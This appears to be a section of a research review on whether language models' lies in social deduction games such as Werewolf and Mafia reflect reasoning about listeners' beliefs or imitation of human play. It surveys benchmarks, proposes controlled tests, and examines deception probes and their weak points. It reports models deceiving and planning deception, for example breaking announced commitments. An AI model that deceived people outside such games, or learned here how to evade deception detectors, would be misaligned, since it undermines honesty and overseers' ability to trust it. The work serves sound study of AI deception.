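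Mirakhor also calls detection "solved", which seems too generous. With two impostors among six players, a crewmate with no information who gave each of the other five a 40% chance of being an impostor would have a detection skill of 0.76, and the models averaged 0.75. They did better with one impostor among five players, averaging 0.87, while an uninformed guess would score 0.81 at the start of the game.

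Newer models may lie better, so AmongUs-X's negative scores may not reflect a lasting limit. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had recent models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf, and describes evil players inventing bluffs on the spot and carrying out secret schemes together. These descriptions don't show whether the schemes came from reasoning or imitation.

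### Lies chosen from a menu

AmongUs-X is much less suited to finding out where a lie comes from, because the software supplies part of it. After a killing, the software chooses a room the impostor can pretend to have been in. For each meeting, it also gives the impostor three possible lies: a safe alibi, a false accusation against a particular crewmate, or a claim that the victim was alive somewhere else shortly before the killing. The model picks one and decides how to defend it.

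A speech checker then screens each statement before the other players see it. It rejects confessions and claims about things the speaker could not have seen, and the model gets up to two more tries. The share of impostors' meeting statements that contained a deceptive alibi was 17.8% with the checker off and 54.6% with it on. Mirakhor added this help because impostors without it often confessed, mentioned the room where the killing took place, or failed to answer when challenged.

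Help from the menu and the checker makes sense for measuring whether a competent lie changes beliefs. But a successful lie in AmongUs-X may not be the model's own plan, and the rise to 54.6% may reflect the checker more than the model's strategy. The comparison only switched the checker on and off, so it doesn't show how much the menu contributed.

The software helps the listeners too. It compares players' claims about their locations with its records and can mark a claim as a detected lie in a listener's prompt. This may partly explain why suspicion of impostors usually rose.

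A different experiment could still use the menu to test whether impostors choose to frame the suggested crewmate more often when the other crewmates already suspect that player. The software records these suspicions before the discussion. If a model always chose the same lie, its choice would not depend on what its listeners believed.

Another limitation of AmongUs-X is that players report who they think the impostors are, but impostors don't report what they think the crewmates believe. *AVCORP* (2026), a collection of annotated Avalon games, covers both suspicion and beliefs about other players' beliefs. If AmongUs-X included both, an experimenter could compare an impostor's estimate of each crewmate's suspicion with what that crewmate reported.

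### Separating the liar from the audience

A lie can succeed because the liar is skilled, because the accuser explains the evidence badly, or because the listener judges badly. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separate these causes using Mini-Mafia, a game with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. In every game, the mafioso kills a villager during the night, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then speak twice each and vote. If the mafioso and the detective vote against each other, the remaining villager decides the game.

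Costa and Vicente give each model one score for each role and predict the mafioso's chance of winning, p, from

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If m is 1 higher than d and v is 1, the mafioso wins 73% of the time. If v is only 0.2, the villager hardly responds and the figure is 55%. Costa and Vicente call v "detection", but the name is a little misleading. When the mafioso is the more persuasive of the two, a villager with a higher v is wrong more often.

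They ran 14,000 games with ten models, covering 140 combinations of models in the three roles. Scores fitted on some combinations predicted the others with 77% less squared error than assuming an even chance every time. A mafioso could seem to be a very good liar just because of its opponents, who varied widely. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, about the same as guessing. In 99.8% of its games as the detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games.

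When the detective accused them, mafiosi of almost every kind accused the detective in return, whether or not it worked. Either a script or reasoning about beliefs could produce this response. With three players left, the mafioso has to turn the villager against the detective, so a player who reasoned perfectly would usually accuse the detective too. The skill score m can't distinguish the two explanations either, because it is inferred from wins, and a well-worded stock reply could also win games.

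One of the printed games shows why it helps to ask listeners for their beliefs privately. The villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, said it was leaning toward believing the detective, then voted the detective out.

### Changing one fact

A more direct test would keep the discussion fixed and change one fact the Werewolf is told about a listener. Nobody appears to have run this test in Werewolf, but it would be simple to set up.

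Suppose five players are left: Ana the Seer, Boris, Chloe, Dev, and Goran, the last Werewolf. Ana has kept her role secret, but Goran has worked it out. Dev accuses Goran because of Goran's past votes. Ana has checked neither of them and suspects Dev. In this version the players vote one at a time. Boris and Dev have voted against Goran, Ana has voted against Dev, and Goran has to vote against Dev too. Chloe will cast the deciding vote after Goran gives the last speech. The game ends with her vote, and Goran wins if Dev is voted out.

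Goran could falsely claim to be the Seer and say that he checked Dev and found a Werewolf. Or he could defend himself in an ordinary way and point out that Ana suspects Dev too. The experimenter adds one of these sentences to Goran's private instructions:

- Nobody has seen Ana's card.
- Chloe has seen Ana's card and knows that Ana is the Seer.
- Boris has seen Ana's card and knows that Ana is the Seer.

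If nobody has seen the card, the false claim may well persuade Chloe. But if Chloe has seen it, she will know from the claim that Goran is lying, because the game has only one Seer. The ordinary defense is then much better, since Chloe has a reason to take Ana's suspicion of Dev seriously.

The sentence about Boris is the control. He has already voted, so what he knows can't affect the result. The sentence has the same wording as the one about Chloe, so a model that reacts only to being told that somebody has seen the card should change its reply in both cases. This is a realistic worry because *InMind*, which tested 11 models on Avalon, reports that general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, often relied on lexical cues.

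The test wouldn't work if Ana had announced that she had checked Goran and found that he was a Werewolf, as she did in the earlier examples. If Chloe knew that Ana was the Seer, she would then vote Goran out whatever he said. The false claim wouldn't make his position any worse, so even a model that reasoned perfectly might make it.

The experimenter should run all three versions in ordinary Werewolf wording and again in a disguised wording, such as the one with weather stations, with the same checks for recognition, making six conditions in total. In the disguised wording, Chloe or Boris would have seen that Ana's station has the clock tester.

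### How many replies the test needs

Suppose the model makes the false claim 60% of the time when nobody has seen Ana's card and 40% of the time when Chloe has. The approximate number of independent replies needed in each condition is

n = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the conditions) / (difference)²

where p is the rate of false claims in a condition. The number 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here the sum is 0.24 + 0.24, and the difference is 0.2, so n is about 94. A slightly more exact formula gives 97.

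Comparing the two wordings takes more replies. Suppose false claims fall from 60% to 40% in the Werewolf wording but stay at 60% in the disguised one. The experimenter then has to detect a 20-point difference between two changes, each with its own random error. The sum now covers four conditions and comes to 0.96, so n is about 188. Rates closer to 50% would require slightly more, so 200 replies per condition is a reasonable target. With the two Boris conditions, the whole experiment would take 1,200 replies.

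The replies also have to be independent. If the experimenter wrote 20 discussions and collected ten replies to each, replies to the same discussion would tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, 200 replies would provide only as much information as about 105 independent ones. Writing 200 different discussions and using each once in every condition would be better.

Speaking order and players' names can also affect the result. In Mini-Mafia, detectives won 7.1 percentage points more often when they spoke last, and players called Bob did 2.2 points better than players called Diana. The experimenter should therefore vary which role gets each name from one discussion to the next, but keep the names and speaking order the same across the six versions of each discussion.

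### Checking what the model understood

A model might keep making the false claim only because it doesn't know that there is just one Seer. As with the disguised game, the experimenter should therefore put some questions to separate copies of the model:

1. Can the game have two Seers?
2. Does Chloe know who the Seer is?
3. How will Chloe probably vote if Goran claims to be the Seer?

The second and third questions follow the design of *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a set of two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important, such as a hidden defect in a grocery item. Each story comes with matched questions about what the character knows, what they will do, and how to judge their behavior (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026). *SimpleToM* found a gap between models' ability to say what someone knows and their ability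 to apply it. A model could likewise say correctly that Chloe knows who the Seer is and then have Goran make the claim anyway. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar problem in a game for models that process images as well as text, where the models' stated reasoning about another player's beliefs didn't reliably change what they did.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) suggests another way to separate these abilities. Many tests of belief reasoning also require a model to keep track of events, so the experimenter should supply a complete record and see which mistakes remain. In the Werewolf test, the record would list who is alive, who has voted for whom, and who has seen which card. If the model then stops making the false claim to an informed Chloe, it probably made the claim earlier because it had lost track of the game.

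It may also help to spell out what the fact implies, for example by adding, "Chloe will therefore know that anyone else who claims to be the Seer is lying." *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that spelling out implications removes many of the mistakes models make on altered belief tests. But the added sentence nearly gives away the answer, so it belongs in a separate condition. If the model changes its reply only after reading that sentence, it can use the conclusion but didn't reach it alone.

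### What the patterns would mean

The table shows some possible results with invented numbers. Each group of three gives the percentage of replies with a false claim when nobody has seen Ana's card, when Boris has seen it, and when Chloe has seen it, in that order.

| Werewolf wording | Disguised wording | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 | The lie doesn't depend on what listeners know, as a script would predict |
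| 60, 60, 40 | 60, 60, 40 | The lie depends on what the deciding voter knows, in both wordings |
| 60, 60, 40 | 60, 60, 60 | The model may have learned advice specific to Werewolf, or found the disguised game harder to follow |
| 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 40 | The familiar wording may trigger a script that overrides the model's reasoning |
| 60, 40, 40 | 60, 40, 40 | The model reacts when anyone has seen the card, even if it can't affect the vote |

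The first pattern would count against belief modeling only if the model had passed the checks. The last pattern could come from a crude cue or from a failed attempt to reason about beliefs. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models try to choose the same answer independently, and varied what each model knew about the other's knowledge. Only frontier models did well. The others failed mainly because they lost track of who knew what, for example by treating private knowledge as shared. A model playing Goran could make the same mistake and assume that Chloe knows whatever Boris knows.

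The second pattern would be the best evidence for belief modeling, but how far the rate falls also matters. A player who always reasoned well about Chloe would almost never make the claim when she could tell it was false. If the rate falls only from 60% to 40%, two thirds of the false claims remain, so the model is probably following habit much of the time.

### Sensitivity learned from text

Even a large fall in both wordings would not show how the model came to respond to Chloe's knowledge. It may have learned a general strategy, such as "don't claim a role in front of someone who knows who really has it", which would also work in the disguised game.

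Models can learn such things from examples. *ToM-Synth* (2026) describes 27,648 artificial training examples about social situations, and models trained on them improved on tests of theory of mind. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) trained small models with explicit "if … then" rules about who had seen what, and their scores on belief tests rose sharply. Ordinary pretraining text also contains similar examples. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while she is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Rocca and colleagues warn that models can do well on tests like this because similar ones appeared in their training data.

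A model may also have learned to drop a false claim only when the prompt mentions someone seeing a card. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o passed simple belief tests but failed others that were logically equivalent. The experimenter should therefore vary how Chloe learns Ana's role. Chloe might overhear Ana telling it to Boris, or work it out from a list of everyone else's roles. A model that understands what Chloe knows should drop the false claim in these cases too.

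A stronger version of the test gives Chloe a false belief. Suppose she saw the Seer's card on the table and wrongly thinks it is Goran's. A model following the rule "if the voter has seen the Seer's card, don't claim to be the Seer" would not make the claim. A model that works out what Chloe believes should make it more often than when nobody has seen the card, because she already thinks Goran is the Seer.

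## Checking the model's stated reasons and internal activity

Before making its false claim, a model playing Goran may write in its private notes, "I will claim to be the Seer so that Chloe trusts me." The note names a listener, a belief and a lie meant to produce that belief, which is close to the definition of strategic deception. An experimenter still has to test whether the stated purpose influenced the lie.

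### Reasons to believe a written plan

A plan that a model writes before a speech can shape the speech, because each token depends on the ones before it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this kind of influence in a small maze where a model has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When they moved part of the model's reasoning from one decision into another and made the model choose immediately, its choice followed the transplanted reasoning.

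Private plans can also predict what a model does. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five models play six well-known games. In each round the players wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose their real action. One game was the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each does better by ordering the expensive meal. In this game GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time, and it had nearly always described the mismatch in its private plan.

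### Reasons for doubt

The plan itself may be an imitation. Guides such as UncleSam's explain why a false claim works, so a model could have learned both the false claim and the words "so that they trust me" from the same text.

A model may also choose a move before it writes down the reason. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, and its preferred move had almost always stopped changing before then, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the later text may therefore have justified a choice the model had already made. The earlier text probably had more effect on the choice, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. An experimenter could interrupt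 Goran's notes in the same way and check whether the false claim becomes the preferred move before Chloe appears in the notes.

A model can also reason correctly and still make a biased choice. In the rock-paper-scissors games of Xu, Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 recommended playing each move with equal probability every time, but it favored rock. The bias is visible only over many games, because a random player would sometimes choose rock too. Over those games, an opponent who always played paper would have an advantage.

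Xu and colleagues found similar biases in Werewolf. On the first night the Werewolves know nothing about the villagers' roles, so they should choose a victim at random to keep the Doctor from guessing the target. A plain language-model agent clearly favored killing Player 0. When two players claimed to be the Seer, the same agent playing a Villager declined to vote 69% of the time, although one of the two had to be a Werewolf. (Xu and colleagues reduced these biases with reinforcement learning.)

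The pretraining data, which Xu and colleagues blame, could produce such biases because a model has to turn its strategy into a single word, and its training text may have made some words more likely than others. But there are other possible causes:

- The prompt listed rock first, and Player 0 is the first number in the list of players. The model may favor whatever comes first.
- Writing "1/3 each" doesn't set the model's token probabilities to 1/3 each, and it has no dice to roll.
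- Training after pretraining may have made its answers less varied.

Forum players go by usernames, so a model's habit of killing Player 0 is unlikely to come from copying their games. An experimenter could reorder the options, give the players names, and compare the assistant with the same model before post-training.

Agents may not always act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are accurate. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* describes Werewolf agents that keep explicit estimates of everyone's role. Their top suspect was a Werewolf 68.6% of the time, and the estimates seem to have helped the village, which won 39% of games with them and 20.5% without. But the agents' individual actions often didn't match their estimates, so an experimenter couldn't assume that a particular belief explained a particular move.

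### Asking speakers to label their own lies

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had models play Werewolf and judge each of their own statements just after making it. The speaker marked the statement as deceptive or not, gave a reason, and chose a type of deception: omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication.

Werewolves labeled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), and Villagers labeled 107 of their 150 deceptive (71%). A gap this small could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers often reported hedging or leaving something out, which the paper's definitions count as deception. The paper's figures also conflict. Its abstract gives a 31% deception rate for Werewolves and a total of 7,320 statements, while its table by role covers only 324 statements.

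Such labels are more useful for interpreting particular statements than for estimating overall rates. If the model playing Goran labels its Seer claim a fabrication, it probably hasn't confused its role with the Seer's. But a label written after the claim doesn't show why the model made the claim.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A model has to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later the user asks for the number. If the experimenter removes all randomness until that last answer, the model is in the same state in every run when it starts to answer. If it then answers 7 in one run and 4 in another, the difference arose while it was answering, so it can't have been holding a different secret in each run.

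An experimenter could test Goran's reasons the same way, by replaying one game up to the false claim and asking 20 times why he made it. If the model answers "to win Chloe's trust" 9 times and "to gain a day" 11 times, it is probably making up at least some of these reasons on the spot. Twenty identical answers would be more reassuring, but the model could still be giving the most obvious explanation for a move it can see in the transcript.

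### Prompts that ask for a plan

The prompts may have produced some of the planned deception in *When Agents Lie*. They asked each model separately what it intended to do and what it would announce, which suggests to the model that the two might differ. The model also saw its plan again before making its final choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only "self-reported premeditation".

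One of their results shows that a planned mismatch need not have a sensible purpose. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama-4-Maverick usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, again mostly as planned. Ordering the cheap meal leaves a player worse off whatever the others do, and announcing the expensive one gives the others no reason to order the cheap one too. This counts as premeditated deception under their method, but it is hard to see what the model could have gained from it.

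In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reports of planned deception reflect the models or the evaluation protocol. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and talked freely in a simulation whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with shared goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, and agents with competing goals in 21.65%. Rounds of impulsive deception outnumbered rounds of planned deception by about four to one when goals were shared, and this ratio was roughly reversed when goals competed.

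Planning therefore doesn't depend entirely on a prompt that invites deception. It did take a different form, however, as the agents withheld information and sent no deceptive messages in 61% to 93% of the planned rounds. A Werewolf may likewise plan to keep quiet, and an experimenter who counts only false claims would miss this. The simulation differed from the earlier games in its rules, model and style of conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

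A test in Werewolf could change only the prompt. Goran would face the same accusation in three versions. In the first he would be asked only for his speech, in the second also for private notes, and in the third for what he wants each listener to believe. Suppose he makes the false claim in about 60 of 100 replies in every version, but his notes mention Chloe's trust only in the third. Then the question about listeners would have led him to state that purpose without changing how often he lied. If he made the false claim more or less often in the third version, thinking about listeners would seem to affect his choice, at least when he is prompted to do it.

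### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of deception in the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations at one layer of the model, and the w's and b are numbers the researchers fit to labeled examples. If the labels are "honest" and "deceptive", a high score means the activations resemble those from the deceptive examples.

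Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used probes in a text version of the video game *Among Us*, with five crewmates and two impostors. They read 5,120 activations per token from the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4. They trained the probes on material from outside the game, such as answers given under instructions to be honest or dishonest. GPT-4o-mini then labeled the game moves for lying and deception. The best-known probe, trained on a standard set of honesty contrasts, ranked a random deceptive example above a random non-deceptive one 99% of the time. The figure for lying was 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

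A probe that detected only the impostor role would match these high scores almost as well, because the deception labels nearly coincide with that role and an impostor's prompt explicitly includes it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might be picking up words associated with impostors or crewmates.

The researchers also tried to change the behavior using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features that researchers can label. Two features related to honesty and deception identified impostors well, but strengthening or weakening such features in Llama-3.3-70B did not give the researchers control over the deception. The impostors either played as before or, with larger changes, began to hallucinate.

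### Falsehood, role and the listener's belief

A probe that separates Goran's lies from Chloe's honest speech may be detecting whether a statement is false, whether the speaker has a deceptive role, or what a listener believes. Only the last of these is directly relevant to whether Goran chose his lie for its effect.

Even falsehood is hard to detect from a model's internal activity. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to tell an ally a secret digit, 0 or 1, and to tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true digit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't tell which of the two it is tracking. On conversations with rivals, that probe ranked the digits almost perfectly backwards, as if the model no longer represented the true digit. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered it every time.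 A Werewolf probe trained only on honest Villagers would have the same problem, because it could be tracking either the truth or what the speaker is about to say.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's probes trained on dishonesty failed on plain wrong answers to factual questions, so they were not simply detecting falsehood. The researchers suggest that the model wasn't trying to be dishonest in those cases. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also argues that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions detect an intention to deceive. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in those probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the training data. But an instruction to be dishonest also gives the model a role to play, so this result is equally consistent with the probes detecting that role.

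*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, describes test results that are evidence against the idea that probes detect an intention to deceive. The probes often raised false alarms when a model was openly sarcastic, recited a deceptive line as an actor, or translated one. A probe could make the same mistake in Werewolf, because the model may be reciting a Werewolf's part.

To separate the possibilities, an experimenter needs examples where they come apart:

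| Statement | False? | Speaker a Werewolf? | Could Chloe believe Goran is the Seer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goran claims to be the Seer; nobody has seen Ana's card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goran claims to be the Seer; Chloe has seen Ana's card | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goran truthfully says that Dev is a Villager; nobody has seen Ana's card | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boris, the Doctor, claims to be the Seer to protect Ana; nobody has seen her card | Yes | No | Yes |

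A probe for falsehood should score the truthful statement about Dev differently from the others, and a probe for the Werewolf role should single out Boris. Only a probe that tracks Chloe's belief should distinguish Goran's two false claims. That probe could instead be detecting the mention of Chloe and a card, so the experimenter should again vary how Chloe learns Ana's role.

### Finding and changing a belief inside the model

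Recent research has found activity in language models that represents what people believe. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a container with one drink and Carla fills another with a different drink. The story states whether Bob can see what Carla does, and the model has to say what Bob believes is in Carla's container. If he can't see her, the right answer is "unknown".

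Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, on two versions of a story, one where Bob could see Carla and one where he could not. When they copied the activations at the sentence about who can see whom from the first run into the second, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This worked from about layer 10 to layer 23. From about layer 31, copying the activations at the question instead had the same effect. The model had apparently used the sentence to look up what Carla did and carried that information forward to its answer.

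This is good evidence that the activity affects what the model says about Bob's beliefs. But the stories were very simple, and Prakash and colleagues studied only 80 cases that the model answered correctly. Nobody in the stories had to lie, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model uses such information to choose a lie.

Li, Shi and Deng (2026) come closer to strategic conversation in *CoSToM*, which studies negotiations over food, water and firewood. They inserted activity from one copy of a model into a second copy and asked the second what the negotiators believed and wanted. Activity from early layers gave the best answers, though accuracy on beliefs peaked at only about 28%. They then trained the early layers to make this information easier to recover, and the model's dialogue improved. But the training changed the model, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the original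 model already used information about its partner's beliefs.

An intervention can also work for an unexpected reason. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) added a fixed pattern of activity to a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, which raised its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. The pattern mainly increased activity related to emotions. An experimenter who changes Goran's lies this way would have to check that the intervention changed the belief attributed to Chloe, and not just the tone of the conversation.

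### Applying the method to a false role claim

No published experiment seems to have changed a listener's belief inside a model to see whether its false role claims change. The method of Prakash and colleagues would suit the earlier test in which Chloe has the deciding vote. Two prompts would be identical except that one tells Goran that Chloe has seen Ana's card, and the other says that Boris has. The experiment would have four steps:

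1. Ask the model whether Chloe knows who the Seer is. Copy activity from the Chloe prompt into the Boris prompt, a few layers and tokens at a time, and record which copies change the answer from "no" to "yes".
2. Check that these copies don't change the model's answers about anything else, such as who the Seer is, what role Goran has or how the voting works.
3. Remove the question, make the same change and let Goran give his speech.
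4. Compare how likely the model is to make the false claim with and without the change.

Copying all the early-layer activity at the sentence about the card is almost the same as rewriting the sentence. Copying only a small part of the activity just before Goran speaks would be more informative, because by then the model would have worked out what the sentence means for Chloe.

Suppose Goran makes the false claim 60% of the time when Boris has seen the card and 40% when Chloe has. If copying activity from the Chloe prompt into the Boris prompt lowers the rate there from 60% to 42%, it reproduces 18 of the 20 percentage points between the two prompts. Copying in the other direction should raise the rate in the Chloe prompt, and copying between two versions of the Boris prompt should not change the rate. If the model now answers that Chloe knows but the rate stays at 60%, the activity in that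 place represents her knowledge but doesn't seem to affect whether Goran makes the false claim.

Failing to change the lie would be weaker evidence than changing it, because the model may store the same information elsewhere or its written reasoning may restore the original belief. Okcu and colleagues found that changing the model's internal activity during its reasoning had little effect on its moves, while replacing the written reasoning had a large effect. The first experiments should therefore have Goran answer without writing notes. Outsiders could run them only on models whose internal activity they can access, which excludes most of the strongest models.

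Some evidence suggests that the test could succeed. Shkolnikov reports that changing what the recipient knew could change a model's preference for a deceptive answer in controlled experiments with two families of open models. Those experiments did not involve Werewolf. Shkolnikov also warns that a model can be sensitive to the recipient and still have learned the deceptive strategy from its training data.

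## Comparing the lies of models with those of people

Suppose experienced forum players and a language model each play Goran after Ana has accused him, and both claim to be the Seer about 70% of the time. We would expect this match if the model imitates people, but also if the model and the people had each worked out that the claim is Goran's best chance, because they face the same rules and listeners. A mismatch would be evidence against direct copying, but it could also arise because training as an assistant made the model more reluctant to lie, or because the prompt told it how to play.

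Designers can use prompts to give a model habits that an observer might think it had picked up from human games. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for a Werewolf competition in which one role is the Possessed, a player who isn't a Werewolf but wants the Werewolves to win. At the start of the first day, the agent's software adds advice about falsely claiming to be the Seer to the Possessed player's memory, with a weight of one million so that the model almost always sees it. The software also makes every player save its last message of the day to announce a vote.

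Arbitrary habits are more informative, because players who reasoned independently would be unlikely to share customs that bring no advantage. Suppose a copying model would claim to be the Seer 70% of the time and an independent reasoner 60%. If an experimenter initially thought the two equally likely, seeing one such claim should raise the probability of copying from 50% to only 54%. If a copying model would use a certain stock phrase 40% of the time and an independent reasoner 5%, seeing that phrase once should raise it from 50% to 89%.

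Habits in the content of a lie are more useful evidence than stock phrases, which mainly show where the wording came from. In one of the televised Chinese games that Song and colleagues collected, a player who claimed to be the Seer also announced a "badge order". This makes sense in Chinese versions that have a sheriff, who can pass on the badge after dying. A model that announced a badge order in a game without a sheriff would almost certainly be copying.

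It can be hard to tell whether a habit is arbitrary. *Speech timing cues reveal deceptive speech in social deduction board games* (2022) reports that the timing of speech, which might seem to be a matter of custom, can reveal that a player is lying. In *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* (2020), Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues found that mafiosi in text games spoke more than other players, even though groups tended to vote out the most talkative. The extra talking looks risky, but it may also have won the mafiosi votes.

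### Are machine lies harder to detect?

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis compared human and machine deception in Mafia. They ran 35 games among GPT-4o agents, each with two mafiosi and eight bystanders. For the human games, they used 28 of the 44 that Ibraheem and colleagues had collected from paid recruits, leaving out those where people failed to vote or had technical problems. GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript, with the players' roles removed, and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one of them was a mafioso.

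| Transcript up to | Machine games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All readings | 52% | 59% |
| Random guess | 38% | 40% |

The detector identified both mafiosi in 8% of its readings of games played by models and 13% of its readings of games played by people. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people in these games.

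The evidence for this is weak. The detector read each game after every day, so its 111 readings of machine games come from only 35 games. The gap on day 2 amounts to two games, since 20 correct answers out of 35 would have matched the human rate. On day 4 the detector did better on the machine games. A random guess also succeeds slightly more often on the human games, which had fewer players on average, and this accounts for about 2.5 points of the overall gap of just over 6.

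Silent players may account for much of the rest. In the full set of human games, 69 of the 334 bystanders never spoke, compared with 3 of the 87 mafiosi. A detector that ignored silent players would have about eight left to choose from, and picking two of eight at random finds at least one of two mafiosi 46% of the time. Ignoring silent players probably wouldn't have helped in the machine games, because the models talked constantly. The human games also seem to have started with a night and the machine games with a day, so the detector already had information about one killing when it judged the first day of a human game.

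The models' messages averaged 110 words, while the people's averaged six. Machine games also had more messages, 269 per game compared with 73, so the detector had to read roughly 29,500 words per machine game and 430 per human game. Kao and colleagues argue that the detector could handle the longer text, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But later days also bring more votes and deaths, so accuracy could rise even if the long messages made useful clues harder to find.

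The detector may also have relied on human signs of guilt. Some of its explanations called a player's behavior typical of mafiosi. In one game it flagged Ronny, an innocent player, as suspicious, partly because he became defensive and hinted that others were steering the conversation. Every player was GPT-4o, so innocent and guilty players may have shared such habits. Even a large gap in detection would not show whether the models had copied their lies, because a model could escape detection either by copying good human liars or by lying in a way that no person would.

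### People and models in the same game

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) made a closer comparison by having Llama-3.1-8B play 21 games of Mafia in which all the other players were people. The model won about as often as the people did, and the timing of its messages closely resembled theirs.

The software produced some of this resemblance. It prompted the model to talk more when it had sent less than its share of messages and to hold back when it had sent more. It also delayed each message by about one second per word to simulate typing. The human-like timing is therefore weak evidence about what the model had learned from people.

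The prompt also asked the model for very short, casual messages, but its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people's. After each game, the people identified the model 60% of the time, when guessing would have given about 15%. A classifier separated the model's messages from the people's with a score of 0.98 out of 1. That score may be inflated, because Eckhaus and colleagues don't mention testing the classifier on messages it wasn't trained on. The same method separated mafiosi from bystanders with a score of 0.88, which is suspiciously high given how faint the signs of deception were in other human games.

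Models and people may word their lies differently for reasons unrelated to lying. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) found that persuasive text written by models has a more varied vocabulary than human persuasive text and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". An experimenter who compares only lies could mistake such general differences for a way of lying that is specific to models.

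In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), He, Huang and colleagues replaced one of eight models with a person in games of Werewolf. The Werewolves won 8 of 10 games when one of the two Werewolves was a person, compared with 9 of 20 in the matching games among models. The village won 7 of 10 games when a person was on its side, compared with 18 of 20 among models. There were few games, and they compared wins and survival, not what the players said. But the same design could be used to compare a person's lies with a model's in the same role.

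### Agreement with winning players

Song and colleagues score models on whether they make the same choices as successful human players. Their games come from *Panda Kill*, a Chinese television program, and involve 48 players. They selected decisive moments for the winning side's most valuable player. At each one, the model receives only the information that was public at the time and chooses among nine descriptions of what to do. The choice that matches what the human player did is scored as correct. A separate test compares the model's votes with that player's.

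Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human players on 72% of the questions about speech, GPT-5 on 60% and GPT-5-nano on 32%, compared with 11% for guessing. On the questions that involved detecting or carrying out deception, Gemini scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 53%. On votes, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the human players most often, at 78%.

Even a perfect score would not be good evidence of imitation. The winning players presumably made good moves, so a model that reasoned well would often choose the same ones. A model that found a different but equally effective lie would lose points. Gemini's lead may partly be an artifact, because the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions and the wrong answers.

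Shared mistakes would be more informative. If many people make the same bad move and a model makes it too, good reasoning can't explain the match, although both could have made an easy mistake independently. The current questions suit this test poorly because a model wrote the wrong answers. An experimenter could replace those answers with moves that losing players made.

Song and colleagues criticize the formulaic speech in games played only by models, quoting a player who says it is sad that someone died and that the group must quickly find the Seer and the Witch. This sounds scripted, but the model didn't necessarily learn the script from human players, since training as an assistant could produce the same polite summary. The televised human speeches are much richer, but Song and colleagues chose those games partly because they were entertaining and their language was varied, so ordinary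 human play is probably more repetitive.

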